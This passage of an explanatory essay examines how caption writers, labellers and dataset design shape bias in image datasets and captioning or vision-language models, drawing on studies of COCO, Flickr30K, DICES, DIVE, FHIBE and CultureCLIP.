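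GPT-4.1 mini wrote one set of descriptions, helped to choose which models' descriptions were fluent enough to include, and then served as the recogniser. Its descriptions got the highest score, 59.1%. This may be because it describes cultures well, or because it mentions the same features it uses to recognise them.

The describers received the museum's catalogue data along with the photographs. If the data included the culture, a model could copy it into the description without recognising anything in the picture. The test would then mainly measure what the generator draws when a description includes the word "Japanese".

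### One model or many people

A captioning model, like a classifier, can drop a minority's choice. If 30% of people would mention the mountains behind a house, a model that always writes its most likely short caption may never mention them, while one instructed to describe everything in detail will mention them every time. Both models lose the variation between people, even though the second one's captions include more detail.

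Ye and colleagues found that LLaVA named more objects than people did, but its captions varied less. Its three English captions named 4.54 objects per picture, while the two human captions named 2.59. To measure variety, the team converted each caption into a list of numbers and took the largest distance between any two captions of the same picture. For English captions, this distance was 0.38 for people, 0.22 for LLaVA and 0.19 for Vertex, even though the models had three captions per picture to compare and people had two.

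The order reversed when the team repeated the measurement with a different, multilingual program for converting text to numbers. The distance was then 0.274 for people, 0.340 for Vertex and 0.475 for LLaVA. The English captions needed no translation in either version, so the reversal must come from the measuring program. These figures therefore can't show whether one model's captions cover a narrower range than people's, even though the first measurement looked like strong evidence that they do.

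The number of captioners seems to matter. Three models writing in English together named 4.63 objects per picture, compared with 4.31 for Vertex alone writing in English, French and Chinese. By this count, a builder who uses one captioner for a whole dataset loses at least as much variety as one who collects captions in a single language.

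## How caption writers describe people, and what captioning models repeat

Caption writers choose their own words for people, whereas ImageNet's labellers could only accept or reject the words the builders gave them. A caption writer can mention a stranger's race, gender or job, guess at it, or leave it out. A model trained on these captions may repeat those choices when it describes other people.

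### What writers leave out

People who describe a picture tend to mention what seems unusual and omit what they take for granted, a habit called reporting bias. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, give the example of writers who mention that a scooter is yellow but not that bananas are. The team also compared COCO's captions with its separate object labels and found that writers mentioned the most neglected kind of object only about half as often as it appeared in the pictures.

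A classifier trained on captions will treat an unmentioned colour as an absent one. To prevent this, Misra and colleagues split the prediction into what is in the picture and what people would say about it:

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned | present) × P(present) + P(mentioned | absent) × P(absent)

Suppose 95% of bananas are yellow, and writers mention the colour of 4% of the yellow ones and never call other bananas yellow. They would then use the word "yellow" for 3.8% of bananas (0.04 × 0.95). An ordinary classifier would give "yellow" a probability of 3.8%, while the split model can give a probability near 100% that a banana is yellow and a low probability that a writer will say so.

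Captions alone can't prove the split is right, because the figure would also be 3.8% if yellow bananas were rare and caption writers always mentioned them. But when the team checked the models against COCO's object labels, the split model recognised objects better than the ordinary classifier.

Nearly everyone expects bananas to be yellow, but caption writers differ much more in what they expect of a boss, a nurse or a baby.

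### Guesses and defaults in Flickr30K

Flickr30K is a set of more than 30,000 photos, each with five descriptions by crowd workers. Its builders assumed that the writers would describe only what they could see. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (Van Miltenburg, 2016) shows that the writers often added guesses. In one photo, a bald man with crossed arms faces a blond woman. One writer described roughly this scene, but others described a boss scolding a worker or a manager discussing job performance. Writers also guessed at family relationships, at people's reasons for doing things and at events outside the frame. They called many dark-skinned people African-American whether or not the photo came from the United States.

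Van Miltenburg searched the descriptions for phrases such as "Asian baby" and "white baby", then sorted all 697 pictures whose descriptions contained the word "baby". The last column is calculated from the counts, using five descriptions per picture.

| Baby | Pictures | Pictures where a writer named race or skin colour | Share of descriptions naming it, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 0.2 |
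| Asian | 66 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 4.4 |

Writers seem to have treated white as the default. The contrast is large, but it depends on seven pictures of Asian and Black babies, and the search found no such phrase for the other 95. The search would also have missed wordings such as "Chinese infant".

Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, looked for the same habits in Dutch and German descriptions of 1,014 Flickr30K pictures. Writers in both languages also named the ethnicity of people who were not white, and mentioned that someone was white only when contrasting them with another person in the picture. Writers in English, Dutch and German all guessed that an older woman in one photo was a grandmother.

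The default depends on who writes the captions. The team cites a Chinese project in which English-speaking writers called a woman "Asian" and Chinese writers called her "middle-aged". In a Japanese project, writers described so many of COCO's pictures as "foreign" or "overseas" that the builders told them to stop. This is good evidence for the first link, that people with different viewpoints choose differently. All of these writers mentioned what seemed unusual to them, but they disagreed about what that was. The Japanese builders' instruction kept this disagreement out of the captions, so models trained on them couldn't learn it.

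Van Miltenburg and colleagues also suggest that writers may have mentioned skin colour to fill the sentence when there was little to say about a picture, because they risked having a very general description rejected.

### Skin colour and captions in COCO

For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 28,315 people in COCO's photos, so that they could compare captions of people with different skin colours. Three workers judged each person's gender (male, female or unsure) and skin colour (on a six-point scale that dermatologists use). The researchers grouped the three lightest skin types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". By majority vote, 61.0% of the people were lighter-skinned and 8.1% darker-skinned, and there were twice as many males as females.

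Most of the workers were white, but pairs of workers of the same race disagreed about skin colour as much as pairs of different races did. This suggests a different racial mix of workers would have given similar labels. But the team accepted only workers who matched its own answers on test pictures, which may have excluded some people who saw skin colour differently.

COCO's caption writers named race for 0.54% of the people who looked Black, 18 times the rate for those who looked white (0.03%). Both rates are very low, so any larger effect on captions would have to come from other words.

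To see whether captions differ by the skin tone of the person pictured, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky paired each picture of a darker-skinned person with a picture of a lighter-skinned person in a similar setting, and kept the 876 pictures in the closest pairs. They then trained two classifiers to tell from a caption alone which group the person belonged to. One used the caption's overall meaning, and the other checked for 100 common words, leaving out racial terms. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 means the classifier ranks every caption correctly.

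| Who wrote the captions | Score from meaning | Score from vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68.9 ± 3.5 | 61.8 ± 3.8 |
| FC (older model) | 55.8 ± 5.7 | 65.9 ± 4.2 |
| Att2in (older) | 55.3 ± 2.5 | 62.8 ± 1.5 |
| DiscCap (older) | 52.2 ± 2.8 | 63.0 ± 3.2 |
| Transformer (newer) | 54.2 ± 3.1 | 66.0 ± 1.4 |
| AoANet (newer) | 56.3 ± 3.0 | 68.0 ± 1.8 |
| Oscar (newer) | 54.0 ± 2.6 | 64.4 ± 2.8 |

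Caption writers wrote somewhat different captions for the two groups. The team had covered up the people in the pictures when matching them, so clothing and activities could still differ within a pair. Some of the differences in the captions may therefore accurately describe differences in the pictures.

Models repeated little of the difference in meaning between people's captions of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people, but the group could be identified from the models' word choice at least as often as from people's. Some of those words were innocuous. For example, AoANet tended to write "road" for darker-skinned people and "street" for lighter-skinned people in similar scenes.

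Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky conclude that the differences are larger in newer captioners, but their table supports this only weakly. The average vocabulary score rises from 63.9 for the older models to 66.1 for the newer ones, but most of the error margins overlap, and Oscar, one of the newer models, scores below the oldest type. Scores based on meaning hardly change. On one standard measure, all three newer models matched human captions slightly better for lighter-skinned people, but so did one of the older models. A measure that compares the facts in captions showed no clear gap for any model.

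Only Transformer used racial or cultural terms, in 14 captions. For 10 of these pictures, no human caption contained such a term. For instance, Transformer described people watching a horse and carriage as "a group of indians". These errors are worrying, but too few to establish a trend.

### Gender guessed from the setting

Writers mention gender far more often than race. More than half of the words for people in COCO's training captions are gendered, and some of those are guesses. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) shows a blurry photo of someone doing a wheelie on a motorcycle. Three of the five writers wrote "man" and the other two wrote "person", though nothing in the picture rules out a woman. For someone curled up in bed under a blanket, three writers chose "woman" or "girl".

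Disagreement between caption writers can reveal some of these guesses. Bhargava found 615 pictures of a single person whom some writers called male and others female. In 77 of them, four writers saw a woman and one saw a man, and in 47 the reverse. The dataset has 5,058 pictures that all five writers described as male and 3,012 that all five described as female. Relative to those totals, if the majority was right each time, a lone writer mistook a woman for a man almost three times as often as a man for a woman.

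This method can't detect guesses that the writers share. If all five assume a surfer is male, their captions agree and the picture looks like a reliable example.

Researchers have also used these captions as ground truth. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) labelled a COCO picture "man" if any of its captions contained that word and none contained "woman", and vice versa. When Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky compared 5,413 of these labels with their own, only 1.4% contradicted theirs, but 32.3% were for pictures they could not reliably label with one gender. A model that writes "man" for a distant skier may therefore be marked correct for making the same guess as the caption writer.

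### How a model exaggerates its data

A model can be more skewed than the captions it learned from, which researchers call bias amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* measures it with the share of an activity's pictures that show men:

bias = pictures with men / (pictures with men + pictures with women)

Amplification is the increase in a skew from the training data to the model's predictions. In imSitu, a dataset of activities, men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures. A model trained on it identified the cook as a man in only 16%.

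A model can produce this effect just by choosing the more likely answer. For example, a set of 100 pictures of cooks might show 67 women and 33 men. The model might recognize the cook's gender in 60 of them, about 40 women and 20 men. In the other 40 it can use only the kitchen, and because most cooks in its training data were women, it labels them all "woman". Its labels total 80 women and 20 men, so the share of men falls from 33% to 20%.

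The same thing happens with wording unrelated to prejudice. About half of the human-written COCO captions that mention one man and one woman use a phrase like "a man and a woman". The captioner that Bhargava tested used such a phrase in 89 of its 95 captions that mention one man and one woman.

Models also don't always amplify the skew. In imSitu, it grew for 45.75% of the activities, and the average increase was 5 percentage points. The result can also depend on the measure. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) cites work showing that one measure for captions gives inconsistent scores depending on which program converts the sentences into numbers.

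The 2017 team reduced the excess by adjusting all the predictions together until the share of men for each activity was close to that in the training data. This raised the share of men among cooks from 16% to 20%. Even if the method had worked perfectly, the share would have returned only to 33%, because the method leaves the dataset's own skew in place.

### Matching the fix to the cause

A captioning model might describe a woman on a motorcycle as a man for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The training data may contain too few women on motorcycles, the caption writers may have written "man" for helmeted riders whose gender they couldn't see, or the model may have relied on the motorcycle instead of the rider.

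Adding pictures can fix a shortage if they show what the dataset lacks. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained one captioner on COCO pictures in which men outnumbered women by about three to one, another after balancing the numbers of men and women, and a third with a heavier penalty for errors on the words "man" and "woman".

| Training method | Women: wrong gender, % | Women: neutral word, % | Men: wrong gender, % | Men: neutral word, % |
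|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equal numbers | 33.8 | 18.5 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| Heavier penalty | 29.8 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Equalizer | 13.0 | 29.6 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

Using equal numbers of pictures of women and men made almost no difference. Burns and colleagues suggest that women can appear in half of the pictures and still be rare in certain settings, and that nobody could balance every combination of person and object.

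Collecting more pictures also doesn't stop caption writers from guessing people's gender or race. That problem needs different instructions or edited captions. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky propose telling writers not to label gender or race. Bhargava replaced "man" and "woman" with "person" in existing captions and trained a captioning model on the result.

To stop a model relying on the setting, builders have to change how it learns. The last method in the table, Equalizer, covers the person with a flat patch during training and adds a penalty:

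penalty = |P("woman") − P("man")|

If the cook in a kitchen picture is covered up and the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5 and "man" 0.2, the penalty is the difference, 0.3. The penalty is zero only when the two words are equally likely. When the person is visible, another term in the score rewards a clear choice between them. Training this way cut the errors on women by more than half. Some of the gain came from using words like "person" more often, and the rate of correctly identifying men fell from 75.0% to 59.0%. The model also still relied partly on the setting. With the people covered up, it wrote "man" about twice as often as "woman".

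Bhargava instead added gender back to the captions with a separate classifier that was given only the part of the picture containing the person. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 83.3% for women and did not fall for men. But when people couldn't tell the gender from the picture, the classifier labeled it as unclear only 47.3% of the time.

These improvements may not show up on standard tests. Bhargava's system scored slightly lower than the original captioner on COCO's ordinary test pictures, whose captions contain the same guesses as the training captions. It scored clearly higher on 182 pictures that went against the dataset's patterns, such as women snowboarding.

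### What current models do

All of those captioners are now obsolete. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested six newer, small vision-language models that anyone can download. The models wrote captions for COCO pictures of one person. They also completed phrases such as "the doctor and" for pictures that showed the professional either alone or with a second person, such as a patient. This second test compared the probabilities of "his" and "her". The table gives the error rate on men minus the error rate on women, so a negative number means a model did worse on women.

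| Model | Captions | Pronouns, one person | Pronouns, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −0.9 | −2.9 | −8.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.1 | −27.5 | −45.4 |
| Idefics3 | −1.7 | −1.5 | −8.1 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.1 | 13.0 | 35.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.0 | −4.4 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The gender gap in captions has almost disappeared, down from about 30 points for the standard captioner of 2018, but the two results come from different tests. The newer test uses only pictures of a single person with a clear gender label, and it counts a neutral caption as correct, so a model can avoid errors by writing "person".

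In the pronoun test, where that isn't possible, two of the models had large gaps in opposite directions. The others had small gaps, at least for pictures of one person, where 2.9 points amounts to two pictures out of 69. A single verdict on "gender bias in vision-language models" would therefore be wrong for most of these models.

Xiang and colleagues also showed the models a few example pictures with answers before each question, without retraining them. Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women in the two-person pictures after eight examples that showed only men, and for 9.7% after eight that showed only women. Whoever selects the examples can therefore change the output a great deal, as adding the word "child" to the label list did with CLIP. The examples affected captions far less, changing the error rate on women by at most about 1.5 percentage points. One widely used measure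 of caption quality barely moved, so a developer who checked only that measure would not have noticed the effect of the examples.

When a picture doesn't reveal someone's gender, many models now write "person" unless a user presses for a gender. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of faceless or hidden workers in 15 occupations and showed them to four small open models. When asked what the worker was doing, three models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, a version of LLaVA, called 80% of the delivery drivers male.

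When asked whether the person was male or female, all four models output "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. If the models were simply amplifying job stereotypes, they would have output "female". The result looks more like a general male default, which would fit Bhargava's impression that COCO's writers often wrote "man" for people who were barely visible. But an image generator made the pictures, and its faceless figures may have had a build or posture that looks male. Only one person checked them for visible signs of gender, so some signs could have been missed.

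Differences can also appear in answers that don't describe the picture. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models a picture of a user and had them write a story or explain a term for that person. In one example, the explanation included an equation for a man but not for a woman. But the measured differences between men and women were small for LLaVA-1.6 and Molmo, averaging 2.3 and 2.8 (scores are multiplied by 100, and higher is worse).

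None of the models in the two gender studies is among the strongest commercial systems, which may behave differently.

### Should a caption name race or gender?

Even a captioning model that never guessed wrong would need a rule about what to mention. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) lists five ways captions can harm the people they describe. One is denying people the chance to say who they are, and another is erasing them by failing to recognise something associated with their group. Avoiding one risks the other. A caption that calls a stranger "a Black woman" assigns her an identity she may not share, but "a person" may leave out the reason someone took or published the photo.

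Builders who want captions to sound human tend to favour naming gender when it is visible. Bhargava argues for this because people usually do it. Burns and colleagues designed Equalizer to do it, but stress that it describes outward appearance, not identity. Van Miltenburg opposes removing stereotypes from the data altogether, because the captions would then represent human descriptions less well, and because a system that interprets what people write needs data on what they assume. These are good reasons to keep the original captions for research, but weaker reasons to train a captioner to repeat them.

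Blind and low-vision readers have the most direct interest in whether captions mention race. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky cite two studies in which such readers wanted captions to mention it in some contexts. They also cite "It's complicated", a study by Cynthia Bennett and colleagues of how people want a captioning system to describe their own identity. Banning any mention of race would go against those readers' wishes, but some people object to a machine guessing their race, and a rule that always required it would override them.

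COCO was not designed around either group's wishes. Its instructions forbid proper names, although standards for alt text call for them, as Wang, Barocas and colleagues point out. When the name is known, a caption writer can use it to identify the person without guessing their race or gender.

COCO's caption writers named race 18 times as often for Black people as for white people, and neither side has much reason to defend that habit. A blind reader who hears many such captions could reasonably conclude that a "man" is white if the caption doesn't mention his race. Mentioning skin colour for everyone or for no one would remove the asymmetry. A vision-language model could also leave out skin colour unless the reader asks, but the hairdresser test suggests that some models will then guess at what the picture doesn't show.

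## What happens when more viewpoints are built in

If a dataset builder's viewpoint matters, changing who labels the pictures, how the builder merges the labels or where the pictures come from should change the result. Several teams have made such changes to repair datasets, and their results also help test whether each of these choices matters.

### Keeping every answer

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) kept every labeller's answer together with that person's gender, age group and ethnicity. They used text rather than pictures, collecting judgements on 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 Americans from a range of ethnic and age groups, each of whom judged every conversation, and removed 19 of these labellers for careless work. That left 104 answers per conversation, while most projects collect three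 to five.

About a third of the answers were "unsafe". A majority vote would hide many of them, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 people call unsafe gets the same label as one that nobody objects to. In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation. They chose "unsafe" when the crowd's majority chose "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. So recruiting a varied panel does not make the labels more cautious if the builder takes a majority vote.

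Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, did something similar for generated pictures. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pictures with the prompts that produced them. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. At least 20 to 30 of these people judged each picture, rating how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

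The differences between groups were small but statistically significant. A randomly chosen Black rater gives a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen White rater with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability is 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gaps shrank when raters estimated what others would feel.

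Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary labelling to see whether such gaps would change a finished dataset. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each panel's scores, and counted the pictures that one panel would flag and the other would pass. Panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged for bias 24 to 28 pictures that the other panel passed, or 5% to 6% of the 450 pictures in the bias category. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary pictures, because the team deliberately chose pictures that earlier raters had disagreed on. Still, this is good evidence for the first two links, because different people chose differently and the difference remained after averaging.

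Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged the same pictures. Their majority verdict and two automatic classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias pictures, and all three often missed pictures that the varied raters considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the usual methods overlook some harms, but they did not know the trained raters' backgrounds. The trained raters may have passed a picture because of their backgrounds, or because they were applying written rules while the varied raters were reporting a reaction. The comparison also used the higher of each person's two scores, which makes the varied raters look stricter.

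### Comparing faces without naming categories

In Sony AI's *New Dataset Labeling Breakthrough Strips Social Constructs in Image Recognition* (2023), Alice Xiang explains that checking whether a dataset of faces is diverse normally requires knowing each person's gender or ethnicity. These labels are contestable, and collecting them raises privacy problems.

Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, showed people three faces at a time and asked which looked least like the other two. They collected 638,180 judgements of 4,921 faces from 1,645 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and recorded who made each one.

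Their model gives every face a list of numbers, one per trait, which it learns from the judgements. It also gives every labeller a list of weights between 0 and 1 for how much each trait matters to that person. The similarity of faces A and B for one labeller is

s(A, B) = Σ (weight × A's value) × (weight × B's value)

summed over the traits, and the probability that this labeller picks C as the odd one out is

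P(C) = e^s(A,B) / (e^s(A,B) + e^s(A,C) + e^s(B,C))

Suppose labellers pick the odd one out of three faces, scored on age and width. Face A scores 2 for age and 0 for width, B scores 2 and 2, and C scores 0 and 2. A labeller who gives age a weight of 1 and width a weight of 0.5 gets similarities of 4 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 0 for A and C, and so picks C with a probability of 94%. A labeller with the weights reversed picks A with the same probability. A vote would record one of them as wrong even though neither made a mistake.

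People disagreed a great deal. When 22 to 25 people judged each of 1,000 new sets of three faces, the most popular answer matched 65.5% of the judgements on average. A model that predicts the same answer for everyone could not exceed 65.5% on those sets, and the model with individual weights equalled or exceeded that figure.

Andrews and colleagues then tested whether labellers are interchangeable. They had the model predict 80,300 judgements of faces it had never seen, first with each labeller's own weights and then with the weights shuffled at random among the labellers. Shuffling reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 52.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so the labellers had consistent habits that carried over to new faces.

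Some of those habits vary with labellers' backgrounds. From the weights alone, a simple classifier could distinguish American from Indian labellers with a score of 86 to 88 out of 100, where guessing would score 50, and it did about as well for regional ancestry. Part of the difference could come from how people followed the instructions rather than how they see faces, because the model learned traits for smiling and neutral expressions even though labellers were told to ignore expression.

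Demographic categories reappeared even after their names were removed. When Andrews and colleagues asked people to describe the 22 traits that the model had learned, the descriptions included "male", "female", "black", "white", "east asian" and "elderly". Labellers may already think in these terms. But the team had also used estimated ethnicity, gender and age to pick a varied set of faces, which made those differences easy to notice and may have brought the builders' categories back.

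### Beauty scores for individuals

The LAION predictor learned one average taste, and an obvious fix is to predict each person's taste instead. Goree, Khoo and Crandall tested how well this works in *Correct for Whom?* (2023). They showed 165 people pairs of photographs from AADB, a dataset with averaged beauty ratings, and asked them to choose the one they enjoyed more or say they had no preference. Everyone judged the same 20 pairs, and then each person judged a different set of 80.

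The old average ratings predicted 42.7% of the new choices, against 33.3% for guessing. For individuals, the figure ranged from 28.75% to 57.5%, and Goree and colleagues conclude that the ground truth represents some people's taste significantly better than others'. That range is much less informative than it looks. If the ratings fitted everyone equally well, a score based on 80 pairs would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

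√(0.427 × 0.573 / 80) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 points. Among 165 people, the lowest and highest scores would then typically be about 28% and 57%, almost exactly what the team found. The ratings may suit some people better than others, but this spread is not good evidence of it. The low average is more solid, although part of it may come from asking about enjoyment when AADB's builders had asked about aesthetic quality.

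Goree and colleagues next used the 20 shared pairs to adjust an existing model to each person. Average accuracy on the other 80 pairs did not change significantly, but the standard deviation of accuracy between people rose from 6.5 points to 12.9, far more than chance would produce. Predictions improved for some people and got worse for others. Twenty choices may be too few to learn someone's taste, especially since some participants said they judged by composition and others said they always picked the dogs.

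### How well background predicts a label

Recruiting labellers by group makes sense only if members of a group tend to label alike, and most evidence suggests that they do so only slightly. Goree and colleagues tried to predict when a person would disagree with AADB's ratings. Age, gender, race, education and first language, together with the pictures' style and content, accounted for 2.3% of the variation, and none of the personal traits had a significant effect.

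Work on text gives similar figures. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text in any of three datasets. In DICES, the most any trait explained was 1.7%. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

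*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) reports that the recorded facts about labellers, taken together, explained 1.4% to 10.6% of the variation across ten text datasets. Recorded facts about respondents explained over 70% of the variation in answers to ANES, a survey of American voters. So facts about people can predict some of their opinions very well, but apparently don't predict well whether they find a given sentence offensive.

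Predicting one person's label from a group's average is an example of the ecological fallacy, which gives *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) its title. If a dataset builder recruits one woman, one Black man and one pensioner, those three people may not share their groups' average views.

The best reply is that a trait can explain very little about individuals and still decide the merged label. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 45% of one and 55% of the other call a picture harmful. Knowing someone's group then explains a share of the variation equal to

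0.05² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01

or 1%. But a panel of five from the first group labels the picture harmful 41% of the time, and a panel of five from the second does so 59% of the time. With 101 people on each panel, the figures are about 16% and 84%. Repeating the calculation for a trait that explains 6.2% gives groups that split roughly 38–62 and 62–38. If only 5% of one group and 15% of the other object, however, both panels will almost always pass the picture.

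This also explains how Andrews and colleagues could recover nationality from their labellers' weights. They used only people who had made at least 200 judgements, which can be enough to reveal a tendency too faint to see in a single one.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave language models each labeller's background and had them predict the labeller's answers. Accuracy for individuals barely changed, from 58.7% to 58.8% in the best-documented comparison. But when the answers for each text were averaged over all labellers, the rank correlation between the predicted and real averages rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The team attributes this to averaging, which cancels individual quirks and leaves group differences visible. The mathematics is right, but the improvement was much smaller for the separate groups (0.27 to 0.30) than for everyone together. Some of the overall improvement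 may come simply from averaging more varied predictions.

Group differences may also be concentrated in certain items. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed two datasets of hateful and offensive text in full. Once they allowed for some people being stricter than others in general, no trait had a clear effect on its own. In one dataset, though, explicitly hateful words affected older labellers' ratings more than younger labellers' ratings. A builder could therefore save money by recruiting by group only for items where groups are likely to differ. Labellers' attitudes also played a strong role across the analyses, so asking people about their views may add more variety than asking their age.

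### When an application needs one answer

An application may have to merge people's answers, because a filter must either keep or delete a picture and someone who uses a screen reader wants one caption. But that gives the dataset's builder little reason to store only the merged result. If the builder keeps all the answers, a search engine for children can hide every picture that at least 20% of people consider harmful, while a news archive can set the threshold at 80%. A single label doesn't allow different thresholds, though it is enough where nearly everyone agrees.

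Someone still has to choose the rule, and a rule that sounds inclusive can remove many harmless pictures. For example, one possible rule removes a picture if any group objects to it. DIVE has about one rater from each of its 30 groups for most pictures. If each rater independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless picture, the rule has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, chance of removing it. Protecting small groups this way requires many more raters from each of them, which costs money.

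### Collecting pictures with consent

Dollar Street and GeoDE showed that builders can collect pictures from neglected places on purpose. Sony's FHIBE adds consent and much more detail about the people shown. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues describe 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people shown reported their own pronouns, ancestry and other details, so nobody had to guess these from a photo. Half of them earned at least 12 times the local minimum wage for the work, and all of them can withdraw their pictures later and keep the money. The mix of places is almost the reverse of COCO's, for which the figures are estimates:

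| Region | FHIBE, % | COCO, % |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7 | 3.0 |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6 | 11.4 |
| North America | 6.0 | 48.3 |
| Europe | 4.4 | 34.2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2 | 3.1 |

FHIBE is for testing models, so it can reveal a fault but not correct it. The team tried it on CLIP and on BLIP-2, a vision-language model from 2023. When CLIP could choose a label that left gender unspecified, it did so for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. It also tended to place people outdoors. When the researchers covered up the person in an indoor picture, CLIP recognised the indoor setting more often, and the effect was strongest for people of African ancestry. When asked what crime someone had committed, BLIP-2 gave more toxic answers for people of African or Asian ancestry than for others, although nothing in the pictures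 suggested a crime.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the direction of the measured bias. Software that detects people was more accurate for those with darker skin on FHIBE, but for those with lighter skin on FACET, another benchmark. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the variation in accuracy to pose and to how much of the body was visible. In FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, accuracy no longer differed significantly between skin tones.

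FHIBE's design also builds in a viewpoint. Participants had to pass a short English test to show they could understand the consent form. This was a sensible precaution, but it repeats, in a milder form, the English filter on web captions. Only 0.3% of the pictures come from low-income countries. The team told participants to leave out trademarks and landmarks to avoid legal trouble, although worldwide training data had helped most with landmarks. FHIBE has a Vendi score, the measure of variety used earlier for pictures of roads, of 69.6, compared with 86.2 for COCO. Including more countries did not bring more visual variety, because people who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand in the middle of the frame.

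Getting consent is also expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and about $450,000 more for legal work, checking and software. It kept little more than a third of the pictures. At $10.75 each, the 400 million pictures used to train CLIP would have cost $4.3 billion. Good pay also attracted fraud. The team removed 3,848 pictures that might have belonged to someone else, and suspects that extra pay for hard-to-find groups, such as older people, encouraged the fraud.

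### Who bears the risk of inclusion

A group that is missing from the data is harder for a machine to track. Adding its members' faces may spare them some errors, but it can also make them easier to watch. If the pictures come from the web, the people in them get no say in how they are used and no payment. People whom the police already watch closely have good reason to prefer being left out of the data.

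Xiang and colleagues offer two replies. First, they point to their consent procedure and to terms that forbid anyone to use FHIBE to identify the people in it. Second, they say a fairer model may not need more pictures of the group in question. Face-matching software was less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and the team traced this to their more varied hairstyles. A developer could make the software less sensitive to changes in hairstyle without collecting more women's faces.

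These replies work better for a small test set than for training data. Sony's procedure costs too much to use on hundreds of millions of pictures. The right to withdraw also weakens once other people hold copies, and Xiang and colleagues note that datasets still circulate after their builders retract them. Neither reply addresses the objection that face recognition shouldn't work well at all. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that even Sony's work on face similarity, which took such care over the labellers, used photos of people who had never agreed to take part.

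### Teaching CLIP with synthetic pictures

Generated pictures avoid both the cost and the consent problem. In *CultureCLIP*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025) used them to teach CLIP to separate things that look alike but mean different things. For example, CLIP can identify the figures in two pictures as elderly Chinese deities, but confuses Yuelao, the god of marriage, who carries a red thread, with Taishang Laojun, who has an alchemist's furnace.

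Huang and colleagues listed 229 countries and eight categories, such as clothing and festivals. They took examples from Wikipedia and from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, which also matched each example with a look-alike and wrote the captions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the pictures, and Qwen scored them. The team then trained CLIP to match each picture to its own name and caption and to reject those of its look-alike. The table shows three tests of cultural knowledge and one of ordinary captions.

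| Version of CLIP | GlobalRG-Grounding | GlobalRG-Retrieval | CROPE | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.98 | 78.22 | 74.69 | 65.4 |
| CultureCLIP | 69.47 | 78.60 | 78.84 | 66.3 |
| New captions only, no look-alikes | 66.95 | 77.43 | 79.19 | 65.6 |
| "CLIP++", also without look-alikes | 46.05 | 49.98 | 73.62 | 28.8 |

Changing the data and the training changed the output, as the third link requires, and performance on ordinary captions did not get worse. The size of the gain is less certain, because CultureCLIP's 5.49-point gain on the first test comes from the best of three settings for the weight given to names and captions. The other two settings gave gains of about 2 and 3 points.

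Huang and colleagues blame the collapse of CLIP++ on the missing look-alikes, which is doubtful because the version in the third row of the table also had none and did well. A more likely cause is that retraining all of CLIP on synthetic pictures overwrote what it had already learned. They also report a version in which they retrained all of CLIP instead of a small set of added numbers, and its scores on the second and third tests are identical to those of CLIP++.

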